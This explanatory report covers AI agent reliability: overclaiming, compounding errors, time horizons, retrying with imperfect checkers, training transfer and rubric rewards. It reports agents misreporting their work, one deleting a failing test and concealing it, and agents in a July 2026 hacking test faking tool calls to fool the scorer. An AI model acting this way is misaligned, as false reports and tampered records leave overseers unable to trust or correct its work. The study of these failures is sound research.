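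NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Shah told a research-integrity conference in May 2026 that the systems had fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The preprint documents a narrower problem, in which the systems ran real experiments on generated data and did not always disclose in their papers that the data was generated. Either way, a reader who assumes that the scores come from the supplied data is misled. The biased selection is partly a design fault, because the software shows test scores to the component that chooses the results. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately misused performance measures. Both systems used models that are now old.

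A language model given only the finished paper could tell faulty projects from sound ones 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, but it still flagged 30% of sound projects as faulty.

### Declaring a project finished too soon

Agents can also stop early on projects that take many hours. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of an Anthropic engineering post from November 2025, describes projects split into sessions, where the agent starts each session with no memory of the previous one. In a later session, the agent may find a partly built program and wrongly declare the project finished. According to the Chinese programming site CSDN, Anthropic's solution included a list of features and a progress log, so that the agent could continue where the last session stopped.

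Anthropic describes a different cause in *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached what it believed was the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Summarising the earlier conversation did not fully solve the problem, but starting a fresh agent with notes on the work so far did.

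The same remedy soon became unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was "gone" in Claude Opus 4.5, while the March post says it was largely removed. Neither post gives a rate, so the posts show that models have stopped early for this reason, but not how often they did.

### Rewards, lost context and saved effort

One proposed cause of overclaiming is training that rewards a convincing final report. If a grader can't tell whether an agent did the work, the agent may score lower for admitting gaps than for claiming success. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributes false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without an equal gain in correctness.

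OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. GPT-5.6, released after this change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of its incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that the training failed, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison, and OverclaimBench tasks, unlike the training tasks, can be completed. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with one copy's grader seeing only the final report and the other's also seeing the record of what the model did.

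Agents may report work they did not do even if graders never directly rewarded false reports. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, they would never have learned to admit to unfinished work. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

A new session may declare a project finished too soon because it has no memory of earlier work. Sonnet 4.5 stopped early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Neither is a good explanation for many of the OverclaimBench results, because all five collections fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested, and four of them used less than 27% of the smallest window. Forgetting also can't explain the behavior of the agent that opened one proof out of 240, because it never read the other 239.

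Agents may also have learned to save effort by stopping before using all their available steps. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which training on short tasks had this effect. In their own results, agents read the smallest share of lines in the two largest collections, although those were also the only two collections of documents rather than code. Agent Laboratory's logs include a more explicit stated reason for generating new data, which was to speed up training or prototyping. Saving effort can explain why an agent leaves files unread, but not why it then claims to have read them, because admitting that it hadn't would take only one more sentence.

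### Whether agents mean to mislead

A mismatch between a report and a record shows that the report is false, but not why. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked the model to approve it. In some runs, the model approved the proof, restated the faulty step correctly, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It may have recalled the standard proof instead of checking the one it was given, in which case its claim was false but not meant to deceive.

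An agent's written reasoning can provide better evidence of why it left something out of a report. Zhang describes an agent asked to update a set of tests. Just before its final report, it noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. The report said the tests had been converted and did not mention the removal. The agent probably hadn't forgotten the removal, but it may have considered it a minor detail, because it had also reasoned that most of the program still worked.

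An incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, shows clearer signs of purpose. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary of METR's investigation, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records tried out ways to tamper with those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. These agents were trying to cheat on a test, so their behaviour is weak evidence about why an agent would overstate what it did in an ordinary file review. But the incident shows that a record is reliable evidence only if the agent can't alter it.

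## What do missing checks cost over long tasks and repeated attempts?

On a long task, an agent that can't check its work builds later steps on earlier mistakes, and one mistake may spoil the result. If it makes several attempts at a task, it may be unable to tell which one is right. Simple formulas can roughly estimate how much each problem hurts performance, although real agents often don't meet the assumptions behind them.

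### How small errors add up

Suppose a market analysis takes an agent 100 steps, such as finding a figure, converting a currency or adding up a column. Each step goes wrong with probability $e$, and the agent catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors. If a single missed error makes the analysis wrong, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$\big(1 - e(1-c)\big)^n.$$

The table gives this chance when 2% of steps go wrong.

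| Share of errors caught | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 96% | 67% | 13% |
| 95% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that catches 80% of its errors can take about five times as many steps as one that catches none, with the same chance of success. In general, catching a share $c$ of errors multiplies the number of steps by about $1/(1-c)$, so low catch rates help little. The model in *REIN* fixed 11% of its wrong drafts, and at that rate the chance of completing 100 steps rises only from 13% to 17%.

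The formula assumes that checking never does harm. If a check also led the agent to spoil 0.5% of its correct steps, the 67% in the table would fall to 41%. If it led the agent to spoil more than about 1.6%, the agent would do better without the check.

The formula treats every missed error as fatal, which is too harsh for some work, since a wrong figure in an appendix may not change the recommendation. It also treats errors as independent, although one error can cause others. If an agent makes most of its errors on a few tasks that it has badly misunderstood, it will complete more of the other tasks than the formula predicts.

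### When earlier errors lead to later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

In the first experiment, the models answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns.

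Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, which could be because the record was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, so length mattered, but accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Length affected larger models less. Some with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but even these did worse when it contained mistakes.

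Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, which may be why. Deleting old turns also helped the other models, but this works only if the latest total is all the model needs. An agent writing a market analysis may need a figure it found 50 steps earlier.

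Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

If one missed error ruins a task, it doesn't matter whether more follow, so the tendency of earlier errors to cause later ones matters most when an agent repairs its errors but leaves them in its record. Suppose the first error doubles the error rate from 2% to 4% for the remaining steps, even after the agent repairs it. An agent that catches and repairs 80% of its errors would then complete 100 steps 55% of the time, compared with 67% without the doubling. The doubling is an illustration, and Sinha and colleagues did not test whether repaired errors have the same effect as uncorrected ones.

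They also looked for the pattern in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures resembled it on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). In one WebShop failure, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These failures show that agents repeat mistakes in more realistic settings, but a wrong plan could cause the same behaviour without any influence from earlier errors.

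### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of accumulating errors to METR's time horizons. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ then completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. The 80% horizon follows from the same formula:

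$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322.$$

If nobody will check the work, a user may need reliability of around 99%. The 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

The model fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 within the margin of error. A constant failure rate would make sense if long tasks consisted of many parts that all had to succeed and agents seldom recovered from a failed part.

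People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. From that, the model predicts a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord gives the 12-hour prediction as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. But the curve also combines people of different ability, and the most able would account for much of the success on long tasks.

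### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

Claude Mythos Preview fits the constant-rate model less well. *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that it was the first model to reach METR's range above 16 hours. If its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, that was at most 0.19 times its 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, its 80% horizon would have been at least 5 hours 9 minutes, and it would have failed at most 13% of three-hour tasks instead of about 20%.

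The exact ratio is uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. The enlarged task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR also takes the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement of how often the model completes three-hour tasks.

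METR has since updated its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) repeats a report that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The Mythos figures are therefore useful for studying the shape of the curve, but not for judging what current agents can do.

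One explanation for a ratio below 0.322 is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Ord adopted this view in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on a new analysis that added a second parameter, $k$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k$ is 1, falls during a task if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. If $k$ is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. The Mythos figures imply a $k$ of at most about 0.7.

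The ratio could also be low because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but its 50% horizon is one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 2.4 hours and its 80% horizon about 37 minutes, a ratio of 0.26. The combined curve would seem to show a falling failure rate, even though the rate doesn't fall during any task.

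*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of the kind METR fits cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however accurate the data. With a ratio of 0.19, a constant or falling rate is possible too. The low ratio for Mythos is therefore weak evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, the agent should succeed on both of two attempts at a one-hour task about as often as it succeeds on a single attempt at a two-hour task. If it succeeds on both less often than that, the failure rate falls during a task, and if more often, the rate rises. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

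Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's data, and none of the main analyses showed a falling rate. For the typical model in the newer release, two successes on a task were about as likely as one success on a task 1.6 times as long, which points to a rising rate. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

The rate would rise if errors led to more errors, but it would also rise if tasks' difficulty for agents grew faster than the time people need to complete them. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and deliberately inserted errors. The test also assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent. Zhao is the preprint's only author and reports checking its proofs and results, but AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting.

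Forecasts of very high reliability are even less certain. Ord's equation with $k$ and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but according to Ord, his equation gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR's data can't show which is right, because distinguishing them would take a very large number of attempts at short tasks.

### Trying again until something works

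Agents can make up for a low success rate by attempting a task many times, if something can identify a correct result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, an agent with a perfect checker has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of success in $k$ attempts. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would reach 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help. On SWE-bench Lite, an older open model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On many tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points.

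If every problem were equally hard, with a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, the formula predicts that 250 attempts would almost certainly solve them all. Even a problem with a 1% chance per attempt would be solved within 250 attempts 92% of the time. The 44% that remained unsolved must therefore include many with a chance well below 1%, for which trying again helps little.

The 56% also depends on using the benchmark's own tests to identify a successful patch. In real use, without those tests, an agent could write a correct patch on its 140th attempt and submit a different one.

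*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, examines what happens when the checker is imperfect, as unit tests and language models are. Suppose a checker accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, and the agent submits the first answer it accepts. However many attempts the agent makes, its chance of submitting a right answer can't exceed

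$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

This is the share of accepted answers that are right, as in the calculation for a model that filters its own answers. The next table compares a perfect checker with one that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a checker rejects every attempt, the agent submits nothing.

| Attempts | $p$ = 30%, perfect | $p$ = 30%, imperfect | $p$ = 5%, perfect | $p$ = 5%, imperfect |
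|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 40% | 18% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 66% | 92% | 19% |

The same checker is much less useful for the weaker agent because many more of the answers it checks are wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, the weaker agent does worse than the stronger one does with a single attempt.

More attempts also produce more accepted mistakes. With one attempt, the 5% agent submits a wrong answer 19% of the time and nothing 76.5% of the time. With ten attempts, it submits a wrong answer 75% of the time and nothing only 7% of the time. The extra attempts mostly replace non-answers with wrong answers that have passed a check. If each accepted mistake did more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer did good, extra attempts would do more harm than good on average, even if running them were free.

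Real coding checks vary a lot. Datacurve estimated that SWE-bench Pro's tests accept 76% of correct patches and 8.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, the 5% agent could reach at most 32% by retrying. Agents' own tests may be far less useful for picking out correct patches. Lin, Zhu and colleagues found that at least 81% of the failed patches from the commercial agents they studied had passed the agents' own checks. If those checks also passed every correct patch, an agent that was right 65% of the time could reach only about 70% by retrying. These were final patches, though, and the checks may have caught more mistakes in earlier drafts.

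The limit assumes that the checker gives only a yes or no, and that the agent submits the first answer the checker accepts. An agent may do better by ranking its answers, or by choosing the most common one among those accepted. Finding the most common answer is easy when the answers are numbers, but harder when they are market analyses, because two analyses can differ in hundreds of ways and both be sound.

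### Combining weak checkers

Using several checkers can also raise the limit. Suppose two checkers must both accept an answer, and each accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they accept 81% of right answers but only 4% of wrong ones, which raises the limit for the 5% agent from 19% to 52%. A third such checker would raise it to 83%.

The gain is much smaller if the checkers tend to accept the same wrong answers, as models trained on similar data may. If the second checker accepted half of the wrong answers that got past the first, instead of a fifth, the limit would be about 30%.

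*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a method for combining many weak checkers without training a model on correct answers. Choosing answers with Weaver worked significantly better than taking the most common answer on tasks including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The gap between producing a right answer and selecting it shrank by an average of 14.5%. Averaging the checkers' outputs was not enough to make them reliable.

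Most of the gap therefore remained, even on questions with known answers. Market analyses might have no single right answer for the checkers to agree on.

### Checking during the work or at the end

An agent that can check its work as it goes needs far fewer attempts. In the first example, an agent that caught none of its errors had a 13% chance of completing 100 steps. With a perfect check only at the end, it would need eight full attempts, or 800 steps, to raise this chance above 67%. An agent that caught 80% of its errors along the way would reach 67% in a single attempt, with about two extra steps for repairs. If the final check accepted 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones, the first agent's chance of success would never exceed 41%, however many full attempts it made.

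This comparison leaves out the resources the checks use, and it favours work whose parts can be checked separately. In a market analysis, an agent can recalculate a total or compare a figure with its source as soon as it writes the number down. It can't check in the same way whether it chose the right competitors to study, and every later step may depend on that choice.

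## Does training on checkable problems carry over to other work?

Training a model on tasks with an automatic reward, such as arithmetic and programming, might also make it better at work without one, such as choosing the right competitors in a market analysis. Karpathy expected progress on such work to depend partly on this carryover.

Transfer here means that a model trained only on checkable problems improves at another kind of work, and improves more than the model it is fairly compared with. The comparison matters because many experiments start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text and often fails to answer properly or to stop. Almost any further training reduces these failures. A fairer test starts with a model that already follows instructions, or trains a second copy of the model for just as long on something else.

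The choice of test also matters. A model trained on math may get better at physics questions, but a program can score those too, so the result doesn't show whether the model would write a better market analysis. Few studies test even this kind of transfer. According to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most open research trains a model on one domain, typically code or math, and reports gains in that domain.

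### Math problems, chat prompts and two kinds of reward

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the training problems and the reward in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same reinforcement learning method. The prompts were competition math problems, web questions from many subjects, or chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer.

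| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Math, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 73.7 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

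MATH500 contains math problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. The other two benchmarks contain open-ended requests, and their scores are how often a language model judge prefers the tested model's response over one from an older GPT-4 model.

Math training with an answer check raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 26.5 to 64.2, although the training included no chat requests. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by 24 points, although almost none of the prompts involved programming. Chat training also carried over to math. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, yet the model scored 79.2% on MATH500 after chat training, compared with 79.8% after math training. That difference is smaller than the gap between two runs of the same set-up. On harder AIME competition problems, the model scored slightly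 higher after math training, at 14.3% compared with 11.7% after chat training.

On open-ended requests, the chat-trained model did much better. Adding the reward model raised the Arena-Hard score by only 1.6 points with math prompts, but by 7.8 points with questions from many subjects. Good responses to a math problem differ less from one another, so a reward based on the whole response has fewer differences to measure.

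Developers can combine answer checks and reward models in training. Yin and colleagues trained a model on math with an answer check, then on chat with a reward model. It scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard.

### How much of the gain is learning to answer

The rise from 26.5 to 64.2 probably overstates how much math training improved the content of the model's answers. Before training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses ran on until they reached the length limit, compared with 3.2% afterwards. If every cut-off response lost and the others were no better than before, this change alone would have raised the score by roughly 8 to 22 of the 38 points. (The range is wide because clear wins and losses count three times as much as narrow ones.)

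Yin and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions, which makes for a fairer comparison. Math training with an answer check raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 45.9. But math training didn't help this model much with math either, raising its MATH500 score from 43.6% to 46.8%, so there was little improvement to carry over.

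The chat-trained model beat the math-trained one on Arena-Hard by 15.2 points with the first judge, but by only 7.7 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge. The second check didn't include the untrained model, so the estimated gain from math training is based on a single judge's scores.

The pattern also appeared in a repeat with an 8-billion-parameter base model, which is still small by current standards. The experiments tested single replies without extended reasoning and included no agent tasks. A model's preference between two chat replies is also a weak substitute for an expert's opinion of a market analysis.

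### Learning from rewards and learning by imitation

The training method also affects transfer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models that did well at math and found that most had not improved in other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of them.

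Huan and colleagues tested this by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other received a reward for each right answer. The table gives average scores on three groups of four benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
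| Conversation, common sense, instructions and false claims | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement learning average in the second row, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain on math}} \times 100.$$

In the last row of the table, most of the gain after reinforcement learning (an index of 29) comes from one test of answering questions in a conversation, where the base model scored only 10.0 and the trained model 28.2. Without that test, the index would be about 5. The score for following instructions barely changed, from 69.2 to 70.0. Imitation did more consistent damage, lowering scores on all four benchmarks in that group. Yin and colleagues also found that imitating math solutions slightly lowered the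 Arena-Hard score.

These benchmarks all have answers that can be marked right or wrong, so they test transfer to other subjects but not to open-ended work. The evidence in *General-Reasoner* (2025) has the same limit. Ma, Liu and colleagues trained models on about 230,000 questions from fields including physics, chemistry and finance. They used a small model to compare each response with a reference answer, because a program with rigid rules rejected correct answers written in another form, such as "4.9 N·m" for "4.9 J".

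They also trained a version on the math questions alone. On MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% before training, 64.8% after math training and 66.6% after training on all fields, so math alone gave most of the gain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the corresponding scores were 32.8%, 38.9% and 43.4%, so math alone gave a little over half the gain. But in Yin and colleagues' main experiment, math training left the GPQA score unchanged.

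Some of the strongest evidence that math training carries over poorly to open-ended work comes from Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They used a reward model to train models to reason about chat prompts, then compared these with well-known math-trained models. The math-trained models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average on chat and creative writing. They also did worse than ordinary instruction-following models on WildBench, a test built from real user requests.

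This evidence is less clear than it looks, because some of the math-trained models learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, which can itself harm performance. But Yin and colleagues trained all their models with reinforcement learning and also found that training on chat improved chat much more than training on checkable problems did.

### Agents trained on one kind of task and tested on another

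Studies of agents use tasks closer to paid work. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and calendars. A program checked the final result of each task against several criteria. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 5.8 percentage points.

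The trained agent's patches added fewer lines of code, and the share of runs in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that long office tasks taught the agent to keep track of its goals and check that each step had worked, which is useful in any long task. They present this as a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't isolate the feature of the tasks that caused the gain.

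In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the agent's work passed, but it dropped to zero if a code change broke something that had worked before. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects. It also completed five of 20 projects that take many hours, longer than anything in its training, up from one before training.

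All six benchmarks consist of coding or command-line work, so the gains show that the training carries over to longer and less familiar tasks, but not that it carries over to work that people have to judge. Mehta and colleagues did find signs that the agent had become better at checking its own work. During training it never saw the tests that decided its reward, so it had to work out what to check. On some tasks that only the trained model solved, it based its tests on the written requirements, while the original model tested cases its code already handled.

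That habit could help an agent avoid making the same mistake in its code and its tests. It might also help with a market analysis, where the agent could check its draft against each item in the client's brief. But the researchers compared runs only on tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so they don't know how often the model tests this way when it fails. Both studies come from Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks.

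### Final answers, written proofs and formal proofs

Mathematics is another place to test whether training carries over. A program can check a final answer or a formal proof, but someone has to read and judge a proof written in ordinary language. If training on final answers carried over fully, models that got the answers right would also write sound proofs.

In early 2025, training on checkable problems mostly didn't carry over to writing proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven reasoning models attempt the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), four times each. Experts with experience of elite competitions graded the proofs. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. Leading models were then matching top human competitors in contests that required only numerical answers. The models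 almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

Some errors looked like habits from training on final answers. In such training, models usually put their answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models did this even when the problem asked only for a proof. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied a condition, then gave only the number 2 as its boxed answer. Models also assumed that patterns in a few small cases would always hold, which can produce a correct answer but doesn't prove it. But the USAMO is also harder than the earlier contests, so the switch to proofs doesn't fully explain the low scores.

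Proof writing then improved very quickly. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had officially reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (post cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 2025). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compared models on several kinds of mathematical work. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows how often a model avoided claiming to prove a false statement.

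| Model | Final answers | Written proofs, USAMO 2026 | Formal proofs of research results | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 17.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 17.1 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | – | 4.5 |

Models' scores on final answers predicted their scores on proofs poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points lower on proofs, though six problems are too few to rank models reliably.

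The rapid improvement in proofs doesn't show that training on checkable answers eventually carried over, because developers can also reward proofs directly once a model can grade them. In 2025, language models used as graders gave some proofs up to 22 times the score that experts gave. In 2026, the combined grades of three grading models came within 0.6 points of the final human-reviewed score for each of three models tested. Humans reviewed the scores after the automatic grading, which may have made the agreement look closer than it was. Even so, written proofs are now much easier to check, and a score of 98% could come from direct training on proofs.

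The false-statement test suggests a more specific failure of transfer. Researchers altered results from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect Olympiad proofs but claimed to prove most of the false statements. This may be because every problem with an answer key has an answer, so a model trained on such problems gets little practice questioning the problem itself. A client's request for a market analysis can also contain a false assumption, and a good analyst would point it out.

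Models scored lowest on formal proofs, although these are the easiest to check. The best models proved 7 of 41 research results in Lean, where a proof may need thousands of lines of code.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so mathematicians still have to check those arguments. Readers also can't tell from the manuscripts how much of the model's ability came from training on final answers.

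### Bringing out existing ability

The case for broad transfer is strongest if reinforcement learning mainly helps a model use abilities it already has. Yin and colleagues' results give some support for this. Math training raised the share of AIME problems the model solved in a single attempt from 7.7% to 14.3%. But with 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 33.3% at least once before training and 38.9% after. Much of the improvement therefore came from more reliably finding solutions that the model could already reach occasionally.

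Even a small amount of unrelated training brought out some of this ability. After training on about 1,000 chat prompts, the model scored 83.5% on HumanEval, as high as it scored after 5,000. If many kinds of training make a model reason more carefully, it should improve at any work that needs careful reasoning, including market analysis.

The argument for narrow transfer is that training teaches a model only what the reward measures. An answer check gives a clear explanation and a confusing one the same reward, as long as both end with the right number. The math-trained model's AlpacaEval score was 27.2 after five passes through its prompts and only 29.9 after fifteen, while the chat-trained model's rose from 42.4 to 61.2. Even with 46 times as many checkable prompts, drawn from many subjects, the 4-billion-parameter General-Reasoner model scored only 30.3.

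Both arguments could be right at different stages of training. The broad gains seem to come early, as a base model learns to answer questions and reason through them. Current models learned this long ago, so further training on math may add little to their other work, as with the Llama model. But the agents that Surge AI trained were already capable and still improved on unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because agents have not yet mastered keeping track of requirements and checking results.

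An agent trained this way might produce a market analysis with fewer wrong figures and no missing sections. These experiments don't show whether it would also be better at choosing which competitors to study, because none of them had experts judge such work before and after training.

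## Can rubrics and model graders replace a missing check?

Training on checkable problems carries over only partly to work that people have to judge. Developers can also reward a model directly for such work if they find a substitute for the automatic check. The substitute may be a list of criteria, a choice between two finished answers, a reference text, or a model that has learned to grade. Each of these gives a score that can be used for training, but the score can rise without the work getting better.

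### Scoring answers against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on open-ended questions in medicine and science. For each question, a strong language model read a reference answer, wrote a rubric with an average of 7.5 criteria, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. An essential criterion was recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, and an important one was explaining why the patient shouldn't get the full calculated dose at once.

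During training, a grading model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria each answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ was 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In another version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall.

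In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 other conversations. The table shows the model's scores after training with each of four kinds of reward.

| What the grader gave | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| An overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
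| A rating based on a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about eight points, and the two together raised it by 12. Training with the doctors' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, so people didn't need to write every criterion. But the best result depended on a good answer to each training question, and good answers are expensive to get for market analyses.

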